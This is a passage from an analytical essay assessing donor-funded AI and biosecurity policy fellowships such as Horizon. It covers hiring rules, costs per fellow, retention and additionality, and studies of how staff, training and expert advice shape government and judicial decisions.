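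The Act works more smoothly for an academic on leave. The law was written on the assumption that most people on assignment have a job to return to, as a professor does. An assignment ends automatically if the person stops working for the original employer, and after four continuous years the person must go back for at least 12 months before starting another. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who worked on AI in the Biden White House, defended his own assignment in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, pointing out that Biden and Trump had both used this authority to hire AI experts.

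The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) gets people into government but does little to keep them there. The Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024) explains that federal employees who go to other organisations on "reverse IPAs" must promise to work for the government afterwards for as long as they were away. Outsiders who come into government make no such promise, and their exemption from competitive hiring ends with the assignment.

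### The rules in the House and Senate

House Rule 24 prohibits members from running their offices on private money, and an ethics committee later extended the ban to donated services because it saw no logical difference between the two. Fellows are an exception, under conditions set out in a 1990 letter to members that is reprinted in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022).

The fellowship must mainly benefit the fellow's education rather than the office, and must not give special interests an undue advantage. An organisation with no connection to the office should run the programme and confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members can choose their fellows, but neither they nor their staff may raise or hand out money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices. Members should also not give fellows work that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor.

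The 1990 letter describes a fellow as someone in a mid-career education programme who still receives their usual pay from their employer. This description fits a scientist on leave from a university better than a recruit whose only employer is the fellowship programme. Members can avoid the ambiguity by asking the committee to approve a programme before they take part, as the letter encourages.

The Senate relies more on disclosure. Rule XLI in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires anyone from outside government who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If an outside body pays someone who works in a Senate office for more than four weeks, the supervisor must report who is paying and how much. The report is due when the person starts, at the end of every quarter and when the person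 leaves.

Offices send these forms to the Senate's Office of Public Records, according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021). The forms identify the organisation that pays the fellow, which may be funded by a separate donor. Fellows above a salary threshold must also file reports on their own finances. The committee sets this threshold each year, and in 2021 it was $132,552. Horizon's standard salary of $130,000 is slightly below even the 2021 level, while its senior salary is well above it.

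The Senate also requires that a fellowship mainly benefit the fellow's education, and leaves the supervising senator to decide whether it does. Donors fund fellowships because Congress needs expert help, yet both chambers accept fellows on the understanding that this help is secondary. In its 2022 tax filing, Horizon says its programme gives specialists "an educational experience" and also helps policymakers get expertise. Both are plausibly true for a biologist new to Washington, but that would be harder to argue for a specialist with 15 years' experience whom an office had recruited to be useful immediately.

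### What each placement costs

The 2022 trial gives the simplest estimate of the cost per fellow. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each. It lists this money as grants to individual fellows and some of their hosts, plus the other costs of running the programme, although the Washington Examiner calls it Horizon's seed funding. The $191,000 therefore covers more than a fellow's salary. It may be less than the full cost of some placements, because a host that received no grant would have had to pay for its own supervision and office space.

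According to its later tax filings, Horizon spent $222,005 as an independent organisation in 2022, when it had two employees, then $4.21 million in 2023 and $5.24 million in 2024, the latest year available. The first-year figure of $2.66 million given earlier matches neither 2022 nor 2023, and may cover a different twelve months. Including the 2022 grant, total spending reached $12.55 million by the end of 2024.

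Founders Pledge counted more than 50 fellows placed, apparently before Antony Blinken left office as secretary of state in January 2025. Dividing $12.55 million by 50 gives about $251,000 per fellow. The actual figure could be lower, since there were more than 50 fellows and some of the money went to workshops and career guides for other people. It could be higher, because some of the 50 were presumably still in their placements and would need paying in 2025. The figure for those years was probably roughly $190,000 to $250,000 per fellow.

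Costs have risen since. At the 2027 rates, salaries and stipends for 35 standard fellows would cost $5.25 million a year before relocation payments, almost exactly Horizon's total spending in 2024. A real cohort would also include some junior fellows, who cost less, and some senior fellows, who cost more.

Horizon had the money to expand. It took in $13.1 million in 2024, two and a half times what it spent, and ended the year with net assets of $19.9 million, enough to cover nearly four years at that rate of spending. Founders Pledge tells donors that the work is highly scalable and that more money will increase its impact. That may be true over several years, but a donation made at the end of 2024 would probably have gone into reserves first. A donor considering Horizon now would need to know how much of those reserves the larger cohort and higher salaries have used up.

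### What other designs buy

The regular Horizon Fellowship aims to turn people from other professions into policy staff. The Rapid Response version gives up that aim to place people in the executive branch as soon as possible. It prefers applicants who have or have had a security clearance, and encourages people who have worked in government to apply. The base salary for its senior fellows starts at $250,000, nearly twice that of a regular fellow.

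A fellowship may add little to the career of someone who has already spent ten years in government, so the donor is paying for their work this year. That is a better use of money for a donor with short timelines, but its value depends much more on the placement itself. If a clearance takes eight months or the office changes its priorities, few later benefits will make up for the loss.

Horizon's Career Accelerator is one of the cheaper programmes. The nine-month virtual programme runs from September 2026 to May 2027, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Applicants go through a similar process to the main fellowship, which may include a paid work test, and can add a funding proposal of about 1,000 words. This lets the programme reach people who can't move to Washington and limit funding to those who need it.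 But no office has agreed to take the participants, so more of them may never reach government.

TechCongress places all its fellows in congressional offices, so it is a clearer test of placement in government than Horizon, which places fellows in agencies, committees and think tanks. The Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship for conservative staff instead teaches AI policy to people who already have jobs in politics. A donor therefore doesn't have to pay a full salary, find a host or worry about whether the person will enter government, but a busy aide can learn only so much about the technology in a short course.

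Research fellowships, such as those at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, mostly provide supervised research and a chance to find out whether someone is good at it. Some alumni will go into government, but many will become researchers, which may satisfy a funder who values research. Counting these programmes as routes into government would exaggerate how many officials they produce.

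Biosecurity programmes tend to rely more on people who are already in the field. The Johns Hopkins emerging leaders programme brings together early-career professionals who keep their existing jobs, so they gain contacts and knowledge rather than a new career. Open Philanthropy gave the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security think tank, $141,222 for a biosecurity fellowship in 2024, after an earlier grant in May 2023. The 2024 grant was smaller than the average cost of one fellow in Open Philanthropy's 2022 cohort. It could have paid for one or two full-time salaries at most, or supported a larger group of part-time fellows.

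A donor needs to know a programme's outcomes as well as its price, because a cheaper programme can cost more per government career. For example, if a hypothetical $10,000 course led one participant in 50 to a government career, each career would cost $500,000, which is more than most full fellowships cost.

### How many fellows stay

In 2025, Horizon told applicants that it had a "100% fellow placement rate". Its notice for the 2027 cohort gives the rate as "nearly 100%", which suggests that at least one fellow has since failed to find a host. These rates cover people Horizon had already selected and trained, most of whom had several offers. They are good evidence that the matching process works, but they don't measure what happens after the fellowship.

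Horizon's retention figures have also slipped slightly as the programme has grown, which is unsurprising, but they remain high. Founders Pledge reported that every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service, at a time when Horizon had placed just over 50 people, some of whom were still serving. By summer 2026, Horizon claimed that over 90% of alumni had moved into full-time roles in policy and government.

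The category "policy and government" is broad. Ten of the original 15 fellows were placed in think tanks, and any who stayed there would count as successes, as would a fellow who left a Senate office for an advocacy group. But the donors' theory of change depends on fellows gaining increasing authority over government decisions, and a fellow can spend a whole career in policy without having any. A more useful figure would be the share of alumni in government jobs two and five years after finishing the fellowship, with think tank jobs counted separately.

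Horizon also claims at least 150 career transitions. It had placed or was preparing to place about 115 people by early 2026, so the total must include some who used its other services, such as career advice. A person who read a guide and had one phone call may have needed much less help than a fellow did, which makes the combined total harder to interpret than separate counts would be.

TechCongress reports a lower retention rate than Horizon, two-thirds, which would be about 93 people if it covers everyone placed before 2026. TechCongress recruits technologists who could return to well-paid jobs in industry, while Horizon also takes lawyers, historians and people who have worked in policy before. A programme can raise its retention rate by choosing people who are unlikely to leave, so the difference doesn't show that Horizon is better at keeping people.

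### Why retention is not additionality

A high retention rate can be a warning sign, because the people most certain to stay in policy are often those who would have entered it without help. Suppose a programme spends $200,000 on each of ten fellows, and nine of them are working in policy five years later. The retention rate is 90%, but the cost of each additional policy career depends heavily on how many of the nine would have worked in policy without the fellowship.

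If a $2 million programme places nine of its ten fellows in policy careers, the number of careers it has added depends on how many of the nine would have entered policy anyway. If two would have, it has added seven careers, at about $286,000 each. If six would have, it has added three, at about $667,000 each. If all nine would have, it has added none, although its annual report would show the same nine placements.

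This calculation assumes that a programme either causes a person's whole career or has no effect on it. In practice, a fellowship may bring someone into government three years earlier than they would have got there alone, or get them a job on a key committee instead of in a less influential agency. Three extra years are valuable, particularly if timelines are short, but they are worth much less than a whole career.

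The effect of a fellowship also depends on who would otherwise have had the job. An extra AAAS fellow probably didn't displace anybody during the fellowship, because many congressional offices that wanted a fellow went without one. But a committee with one permanent vacancy for a technology adviser will usually fill it, so a former fellow who gets the job takes the place of another candidate. The programme's contribution is then the difference between the two candidates, which could be large if the other had no technical knowledge and close to zero if the other was also a good engineer.

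### Asking fellows what made the difference

The easiest way to estimate a fellowship's additionality is to ask fellows whether it changed their decisions. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service and all planned to continue. But Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

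These answers are useful evidence, since fellows know their own circumstances better than an outside evaluator does. But the answers probably overstate the effect. Current fellows depend on Horizon for their salaries and for help with their next job, and former fellows have reason to be grateful to it. Even someone with two other policy offers could also honestly say that the fellowship had some effect on their decision.

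A better interview would ask fellows which other jobs they had applied for when Horizon's offer arrived, whether they had received any other offers, and what they would have done next if Horizon had turned them down. The interviewer could then estimate the probability of that alternative before learning how the fellow's career turned out. It would be even better to ask applicants these questions before Horizon makes its decisions, when gratitude for a fellowship can't affect their answers.

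Open Philanthropy has also asked people whose work it values which organisations and experiences influenced their careers. This kind of survey is good for comparing influences on people who succeeded, but much less useful for judging a programme, because it leaves out participants who went on to do something else. If 20 successful people credit a course, a donor still needs to know whether 30 people took it or 3,000.

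### Comparing people just above and below the line

Horizon's rejected applicants could provide much stronger evidence. Suppose selectors score every finalist on the interviews and the work test, then make offers down the list until the places run out. The last few to get an offer will be very similar to the first few who miss out. If those who got offers are much more likely to be working in government five years later, the fellowship is the most likely explanation. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

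A comparison of accepted and rejected applicants should include everyone who received an offer, even those who declined it. People who decline often have good alternatives in industry, so leaving them out would make the accepted group look more committed to government than the rejected group for reasons unrelated to the fellowship. An evaluator could find most outcomes on public professional profiles, without relying on rejected applicants to answer a survey.

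The method is weaker if selectors don't stick to the scores. If they promote a borderline applicant because she seems determined to work in government, the two groups will differ in a trait that predicts the outcome. Horizon could avoid this by holding a lottery among the applicants it can't rank. This wouldn't make its choices any worse, since it has no basis for choosing between them, though it may sound unfair.

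The bigger difficulty is small samples. Suppose an evaluator compares ten people on each side of the line, and about half of them end up in government. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly plus or minus 44 percentage points, so the evaluator could easily miss even a large effect. With 50 people on each side, which might take five cohorts to collect, the margin falls to about 20 points. The evaluator could then detect a fellowship that raised the chance of a government career from 40% to 80%, but would probably miss a rise from 40% to 50%.

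Even a perfect comparison would measure only what Horizon adds when other fellowships are available. A rejected Horizon applicant might go to TechCongress or AAAS and end up in the same Senate office. The study would then correctly find that Horizon had added little for that person, even though without any fellowship the applicant might have stayed in industry. The comparison helps a donor choose between Horizon and another charity, but a donor deciding whether to fund this kind of work at all needs to know how much fellowships add overall.

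The result would also apply only to people near the selection cutoff. The strongest applicants may gain less from a fellowship because they have more ways into government without it, or they may gain more because they get better placements. For a donor paying to expand the programme, borderline applicants are the right group to study because they would fill the extra places.

AAAS could more easily run such a study. Its classes are so much larger than Horizon's that a single year might supply enough borderline applicants, and it has five decades of alumni, long enough to see who reached a senior post. But most of those alumni never worked on AI or engineered pandemics, so to apply the results to those fields, a donor would have to assume that a fellowship helps a programmer about as much as it helps a geologist.

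A five-year follow-up of the 2027 cohort wouldn't finish until after 2032, which is a further problem for donors with short timelines. They could settle for an earlier measure, such as whether each applicant has a government job related to AI or biotechnology a year after the placements end. For fellows who serve a single 12-month term, that result would be available in the summer of 2029. Horizon would need to start keeping applicants' scores now, while it is still choosing the cohort.

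## How much staff can change what governments decide

A fellow who goes on to work in government lowers risk only if they change what it does. Members of Congress depend on their staff. They have to take positions on hundreds of proposals, many of them technical, while spending perhaps half their time raising money, as Montgomery and Nyhan explain in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2017).

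But members also choose their staff, and tend to choose people who already agree with them. The political scientist John Kingdon noticed in 1973 that members' votes closely matched their aides' positions, and thought hiring explained most of the match. By 1989 he accepted that aides might have more influence than he had thought. Anyone studying AI fellows faces the same problem. An office with an AI expert and an AI bill may have taken on the expert because it already wanted the bill.

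### How an aide affects a decision

Much of an aide's power comes from choosing what reaches the member or senior official who makes the decision. An aide decides which reports to summarise, which meetings to recommend and which options to put in a memo. A fellow can do this within a narrow subject, but only senior staff can do it across the official's whole agenda. A legislative director or chief of staff will also often read a fellow's memo before the official does, and can remove anything in it.

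Aides also draft text. If a bill applies to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, the number in the definition determines which companies it covers. An aide who knows the technology can improve that definition within weeks of arriving, although more senior staff will check it.

Vetting outside claims probably suits a new fellow best, because it relies on knowledge the fellow already has. For example, a biologist can tell a senator that a company's safety test would miss the most dangerous organisms. This influence is hard to observe, because the result may be that a bad clause never gets into a bill.

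Brokering deals between offices is much harder for a newcomer. Senator Mitch McConnell said he could not have made three major deals with then-Vice President Joe Biden without McConnell's deputy chief of staff, Rohit Kumar, who had previously advised two other Republican leaders. A fellow hasn't had years to build such contacts. Fellows who train together do know people in other offices, which may help them find a co-sponsor or learn what another committee is planning, but they can't commit their own senator to a deal.

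The last route is implementing laws. Agency staff write the detailed rules, decide which cases to examine and run the programmes Congress has funded. A fellow in an agency can do some of this work, and one early fellow helped run the free COVID test programme. But writing a major rule can take longer than a fellowship lasts, and a permanent official usually has to approve it.

How much a congressional fellow can do also depends on when they arrive. Bills that haven't passed lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so a fellow who arrives in the summer of 2028 will have about six months, with an election in the middle, before the office has to start again on any unfinished bill. A fellow who arrives in the summer of 2027 can work on the same bill for a full year.

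Staff experience generally seems to help members legislate. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites a positive correlation between an office's combined staff experience and its member's legislative record. But this may be because effective members find it easier to keep experienced staff.

### Aides who move between House offices

Montgomery and Nyhan looked for staff influence by following aides who changed jobs within the House. If aides take their expertise and contacts with them, two members who have employed the same aide should behave more alike than their parties, districts and seniority would predict. They used employment records to link members in the seven Congresses from 1997 to 2010. They included senior staff, such as chiefs of staff, and policy staff, such as legislative assistants, but not committee staff.

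The researchers compared members on two scores. The first measures effectiveness, based on how many bills a member sponsors, how important the bills are and how far they get. The second places members on a left–right scale according to their votes.

Members who had shared a senior aide were slightly more alike in effectiveness. If the members linked to an office scored one point higher on average, the model would predict a score 0.043 points higher for that office (95% interval 0.0095 to 0.096). This effect is small, since the average score is about one and the standard deviation about 1.5. Adding policy staff to the network reduced the estimate to 0.013, with an interval that included zero.

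Voting showed the opposite pattern. Sharing senior staff had no detectable relationship with how members voted, but the combined network of senior and policy staff had a coefficient of 0.028, reliably above zero. The study suggests that senior staff negotiate and move bills, while policy staff advise on the hundreds of matters that come to a vote. Party, district and the model's other variables already explained most of the variation in voting, leaving little for shared staff to explain.

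One example in the paper makes the effect look larger. It estimates that a committee chair's extra effectiveness raised the scores of members linked through senior staff by 0.44 points. That estimate uses the coefficient for the Congress of 2003–04, which at 0.193 was by far the largest of the seven. Using the pooled coefficient instead gives roughly 0.08 points.

Similar members may also hire the same people. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis with junior staff, who should have little influence, and with senior aides whom two members would share only in the future. Neither test showed a clear relationship for effectiveness. But the interval for future senior aides ran from −0.033 to 0.071, which includes the 0.043 that the study attributes to influence, so hiring could still explain the result. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, sharing personal staff has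 no consistent effect on voting, and members who do so sometimes vote less alike than expected.

Most Horizon fellows in Congress do work closer to that of a legislative assistant than a chief of staff. The study therefore gives some reason to expect fellows to have a small effect on votes, and less reason to expect them to get more bills passed. It also measures only how similar offices are, so an aide who made two offices equally bad at legislating would raise the coefficient as much as one who made both better.

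Another way to detect staff influence is to look at what happens when staff leave. In 1995 the House abolished legislative service organisations, which had given some groups of members shared staff. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* examines the leaders of those groups and concludes that the loss hurt their legislative work. Because the House imposed the cut, it is less likely to reflect a member's own hiring choices. But control of the House also changed parties in 1995, so a study has to separate the effect of losing staff from the effect of losing the majority.

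### Connecting congressional offices with researchers

The best experimental evidence from Congress comes from a programme that did not place staff in offices. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to receive either help from researchers or publicly available research materials. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers to either the programme or a standard course on working with policymakers.

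Programme staff first asked each office in the main group what it needed to know about child and family policy. They then trained a small team of researchers with relevant expertise and arranged meetings. Offices could ask the researchers for a factsheet, a briefing, testimony or comments on the wording of a bill.

The offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation in the six months after the programme began, 405 of them on children and families. Crowley and colleagues searched those 405 for signs of research use, such as references to studies or requests for new ones, and found them in 108. Compared with the control offices, about 23% more of the offices with researchers introduced at least one child or family bill with this language, and about 21% fewer introduced one without it. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a child or family bill of any kind, and their use of research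 language had not differed before the trial.

It isn't clear whether the 23% is a gap in percentage points or a proportional increase. Across both groups, 65% of offices introduced a bill with research language. If the groups were the same size, a gap in percentage points would mean rates of roughly 77% and 54%, while a proportional increase would mean roughly 72% and 58%. Either difference would be a substantial effect for a few meetings.

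The survey results were weaker. Staff in the main group placed 7% more value on research as a way of understanding issues, but no more on using it directly to design policy. Citing studies doesn't necessarily make a bill better, and the trial counted asking for more research as research use. The trial followed bills only until they were introduced, and the team that ran the programme also evaluated it.

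Even so, the trial shows that outside experts can change what congressional offices write, at least in a field with plenty of published studies. Fewer studies settle questions in AI policy, so researchers may have less to offer there. But a fellow who works in the office every day can respond to far more requests than a visiting academic. The trial didn't measure the effect of that extra access, because no office in it received a full-time expert.

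### Officials who decide for themselves

Individual staff have clearer effects when they make decisions themselves. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, studied 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. Because many purchasing officers bought for several organisations and many organisations used several officers, the economists could see whether the price of the same kind of item changed when a school or hospital switched officers.

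Officers and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, with each contributing about half of that. If the least effective quarter of buyers had performed as well as those at the 75th percentile, Russia would have spent about 12% less, saving some $10 billion a year. Prices fell sharply when an organisation switched to a more effective officer, which makes it more likely that the officers caused the difference.

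Staff also changed how well a policy worked. To favour domestic producers, Russia sometimes paid suppliers of foreign-made goods only 85% of their winning bid. Best and colleagues estimate that this rule saved 12% when the least effective quarter of buyers applied it, but only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. The rule encouraged local firms to bid, which helped most where few firms had been bidding before. The best law may therefore depend on how effective the agency applying it is.

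These results support the idea that staff matter when they carry out a law. But a procurement officer buying a standard item has a clear target, the lowest price, and controls much of the process. An official writing an AI safety rule has no such target, and several other people will revise the draft. Half of the effect came from organisations, which should also concern fellowship donors because an excellent fellow can't make up for a badly run agency.

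Officials already in post can also be taught new knowledge. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) describes a trial with Pakistani "deputy ministers", who are civil servants recruited by competitive examination. Some received *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to statistical methods for telling cause from correlation, and others received a self-help book. According to Development Impact's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, participants then summarised their book and wrote about how they would use it. Both groups also had lectures from their book's author, so the trial compares two demanding courses with different content.

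The statistics course raised officials' scores in national research methods and public policy exams by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations, according to a 2022 conference abstract by Mehmood. It also raised the value they said they placed on quantitative evidence by 1.32 standard deviations, and their commissioning of randomised trials by 300%. These effects are very large. The exam scores and commissioning decisions are more convincing than the stated values, because officials who have just finished a statistics course know what their teachers would like them to say about evidence.

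The trial's registration gives little protection against selective reporting, because Chen and colleagues registered it in December 2022, more than a year after the first draft of the paper. Before the draw, the officials chose better or worse odds of getting the statistics book, which makes it possible to separate their interest in statistics from the effect of learning it. This is a strength, because fellowship programmes mostly attract people who are already interested.

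### The Manne courses for federal judges

The closest precedent for donors who want to change government decisions through expertise is a two-week economics course for judges. Henry Manne, a law professor, started the course, called the Economics Institute for Federal Judges, in 1976 at the Law and Economics Center, then part of the University of Miami. Businesses and conservative foundations supplied much of the money. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, according to *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024).

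The center paid for judges to stay at a beachside hotel and invited them to bring their families. Economists including Milton Friedman on the right and Paul Samuelson on the left taught them about property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, wrote that the instruction was "far more intense than the Florida sun".

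Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, partly to avoid accusations that donors were targeting particular judges. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could take, so some waited for a later session. Researchers can use that delay to study the course's effect.

Ash and colleagues studied the course's effect using about 200,000 appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences. They mainly compared judges who attended at different times, because the rulings of judges who never attended were already following a different trend. Suppose two judges on the same appeals court both want to attend, and one goes in 1980 and the other in 1984. Federal appeals courts assign cases more or less at random, so the two see similar disputes. If the first judge's rulings change after 1980 and the second judge's don't, the course is a plausible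 reason.

#### What changed in the judges' rulings

Judges used more economic language in their opinions after the course, by about 0.3 standard deviations in the short run and about half a standard deviation in the early years. They also voted against federal labour and environmental agencies about 16 or 17 percentage points more often. Early law-and-economics scholars had criticised labour and environmental regulation more than other kinds.

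In criminal cases, judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and sentences grew about 20% longer. The likelihood of prison rose 8 points for non-drug crimes. The rise for drug crimes was smaller and not statistically significant, which fits the views of instructors such as Friedman, who favoured legalising drugs.

In a smaller set of cases, people had labeled each vote as liberal or conservative. Conservative voting in economic cases rose by 30 percentage points in the short run, but the more cautious estimates were much lower. Other cases showed no clear effect. The lowest estimate, 5 points, implies that the course changed about 9% of the votes that would otherwise not have been conservative. For comparison, a well-known study of Fox News found that the channel persuaded about 12% of viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican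 to do so.

Ash and colleagues use the 5-point estimate to calculate the course's effect on the courts as a whole. Conservative voting rose by 20 points between the mid-1970s and early 2000s. If 40% of judges attended and each became 5 points more conservative, the course produced 2 of those points, a tenth of the rise. This rough calculation assumes that the effect lasted, which the study can't establish because its main comparison becomes much less informative once most judges have attended.

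#### How reliable the results are

In most versions of the analysis, judges' votes on regulatory cases were already changing in the three years before they attended the course, which weakens the evidence that the course changed them. Some judges may have become more conservative first and then signed up. The earlier trend disappears, while the effect of the course remains, when the study accounts for how many of a judge's colleagues had attended or for judges with missing years of data. The result also holds only when each year of a judge's votes gets equal weight, not when each case does.

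Some of the paper's claims weakened in later versions. A 2017 draft reported that judges picked up economic language from colleagues who had attended the course, but the later version finds little evidence of effects on colleagues. An earlier abstract also reported that trained judges favoured laxer antitrust enforcement. The later version has only about 100 antitrust cases in its main comparison, and its estimates for them are mostly noisy. Businesses had helped pay for the course with antitrust in mind, but the clearest measured effects were in other areas of law.

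The results still make it likely that the course changed some rulings, because judges' language, regulatory votes and sentencing all changed after they attended. These are different measures, drawn from two levels of court. How much the course changed rulings is much less certain.

#### Training that carried an ideology

The Manne course's measured effects were politically conservative, even though it taught mainstream economics and many Democratic appointees praised it. Judges did not use more statistical language afterwards, and may have used less, so they seem to have learned a way of thinking about cases more than technical methods.

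Learning economics need not have led judges to give tougher sentences, because comparing costs and benefits could also have drawn their attention to what prison costs taxpayers, prisoners' families and the economy. George Priest, a regular instructor, later said that the programme confined its liberal economists to uncontroversial topics. The choice of teachers and examples may have influenced judges as much as the economics did.

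Scholarly standards can make an ideological message more persuasive. Ash and colleagues suggest that judges would have seen through obvious advocacy but trusted economists with academic reputations to protect. Training can also change values directly. In Mehmood, Naseer and Chen's *Altruism in governance* (2024), Pakistani officials who were taught that empathy is useful became at least 0.4 standard deviations more altruistic, and their blood donations doubled when blood banks asked for their exact type.

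A fellowship for AI experts could work in a similar way without anyone telling fellows what to support. A training programme that spends two sessions on engineered pandemics and none on algorithmic discrimination gives fellows the impression that pandemics matter more, even if every lecture is accurate. The Manne results suggest that such choices are likely to affect decisions, whether or not donors intend them to.

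### What the conservative foundations paid for

In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), the political scientist Steven Teles describes the Manne course as part of a much larger effort. Foundations funded law-and-economics programmes at universities, conservative public-interest law firms and the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Some of the early firms achieved little. Teles attributes much of the movement's later success to long-term investment in people, ideas and networks. Donors can't easily measure the results of such spending after a year or two.

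Business donors were less patient. Manne told Teles that he stressed antitrust when he asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, and that all of them paid within weeks.

The statistical evidence fits Teles's emphasis on networks. The Law and Economics Center kept sending material to judges after the course and invited them to more events. Republican appointees who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, and attendees in general were more likely to hire clerks from George Mason University's law school, where the center later moved. The measured effect of the two-week course in Florida may therefore include the effects of years of later contact.

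For AI and biosecurity donors, this history supports paying for alumni networks and senior contacts as well as first placements. But the conservative movement succeeded, and historians write less about failures. Other foundations may have funded networks just as patiently without changing anything. The conservative movement also had decades to work, which donors with short timelines don't expect to have.

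### From judges to congressional aides

Training a federal judge should have a much larger effect than placing a fellow in the Senate, even if both learn equally well. A federal judge has life tenure and can decide a case the week after a course ends. Trained judges sat on panels in more than 84,000 appeals court decisions, and other courts cited their opinions as precedent. A Senate fellow advises someone who advises a senator, and that senator has one vote in a hundred.

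Supreme Court clerks are a better comparison because they are junior lawyers who usually stay for only a year. Ash and colleagues cite research showing that changes in the ideology of a justice's clerks sometimes shift the justice's votes, so short-term assistants can affect even very independent people. But a justice typically has four clerks, who work closely on the most important cases, while a fellow may be one of dozens of people in a senator's office.

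Studies of other decision-makers found similar effects. Utility regulators set prices more in line with standard financial theory after taking a finance course, and Brazilian mayors changed policies after researchers told them the results of policy experiments. In both cases, the people who received the information had the authority to act on it. This is a reason to fund short courses for members of Congress and senior officials as well as salaries for junior staff.

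Aides may have more influence on AI policy than on most subjects. The House voting results come mainly from issues on which the parties already had positions, so party explains nearly all of the votes. A member with no settled view on how to test an AI model has more use for an adviser. This extra influence will shrink if the parties adopt firm positions on AI, and none of these studies measures how large it is now.

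### What is known about AI and biosecurity fellows

According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a Horizon fellow by October 2023, and Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, relied on all three senators for AI legislation. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The congressional offices were guarded about what their fellows did.

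| Office | Fellow's subject | What the office told Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Heinrich | AI | The senator decides policy, and senior staff always supervise the fellow |
| Senator Rounds | AI | No reply |
| Senator Young | Biosecurity | The fellow has little involvement in AI and works mainly on the senator's role on a national biotechnology commission |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | AI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on AI licensing |
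| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow helps advance the committee's AI priorities under the direction of policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act |

Politico concluded that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. Its evidence included a web page where Open Philanthropy wrote that fellows would draft legislation and educate members, and photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI. The web page describes only what the funder expected fellows to do. The two fellows' attendance at the forum doesn't show that they helped write bills, since anyone from a senator's staff might have gone.

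The offices' answers have their own bias, because a senator has good reason to tell a reporter that a fellow funded by an outside donor has little influence. Fellowship programmes have the opposite incentive when they talk to donors. Young's office gave a more specific and believable account than most. A biotechnology commission is a specialised subject that few others in the office know well, so a biosecurity fellow could plausibly have more influence on it than one of several aides would have on AI.

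Several of these offices produced AI proposals. In July 2023, Heinrich, Rounds and Young backed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared computing power and data. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would require companies to obtain licences for advanced AI. Fellows worked in these offices, but that is only weak evidence that they influenced the proposals.

Heinrich is a good example of the difficulty. He co-founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019, about three years before the first Horizon fellows started, so he would probably have sponsored AI bills without a fellow. His fellow may still have improved the bills, for example by correcting a definition or spotting a loophole, but no such change appears in the public record.

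The Commerce Committee's decision to hire its fellow permanently is somewhat better evidence, since it suggests the fellow was useful. But a useful aide may mostly save an office time in doing what it had already decided to do.

To show influence, an evaluator would need to identify a decision that would have gone differently without the fellow. Dated drafts would help, particularly if they showed that a clause changed after the fellow's comments and that the change survived later edits. Colleagues could say whether anyone else had raised the same point. Offices rarely publish such material, but they might share it in confidence with an evaluator who agreed not to name them.

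Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so in every cohort some offices want a fellow and don't get one. An evaluator could also compare the AI and biotechnology bills from these offices with those from offices that got a fellow, over the following two years. This would be imperfect, because fellows may prefer the offices that are already most active. A lottery for introductions among equally suitable offices would reduce this problem, and Crowley and colleagues have already shown that congressional offices will take part in a randomised trial.

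## Whether the resulting policies lower catastrophic risk

Even if a funded expert changes a decision, donors still need that decision to make a catastrophe less likely. This last link in their theory of change is the hardest to check. The American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons has the longest record. Rules on buying synthetic DNA, export controls on AI chips and the federal institute that tests AI models are newer and less settled.

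### Why lower risk is hard to observe

Catastrophes are rare, so a few years without one are weak evidence that a policy works. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic is 1% a year and a new law might halve it. The chance of ten years without such a pandemic is about 90% if the law does nothing and 95% if it works. Someone who initially gave even odds that the law worked should be only about 51% confident after those ten years.

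A pandemic would be stronger evidence, but it wouldn't settle the question either. The same person should still think there was about a one-in-three chance that the law had halved the risk.

Evaluators therefore have to look at a policy's intermediate effects, such as how many weapons are under guard, and then argue that those effects lower catastrophic risk. That argument is easy for guarding warheads, because almost everyone agrees that a stolen one would be dangerous. For AI chip policies, most of the disagreement is about whether the intermediate effects lower the risk.

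### Securing Soviet nuclear weapons

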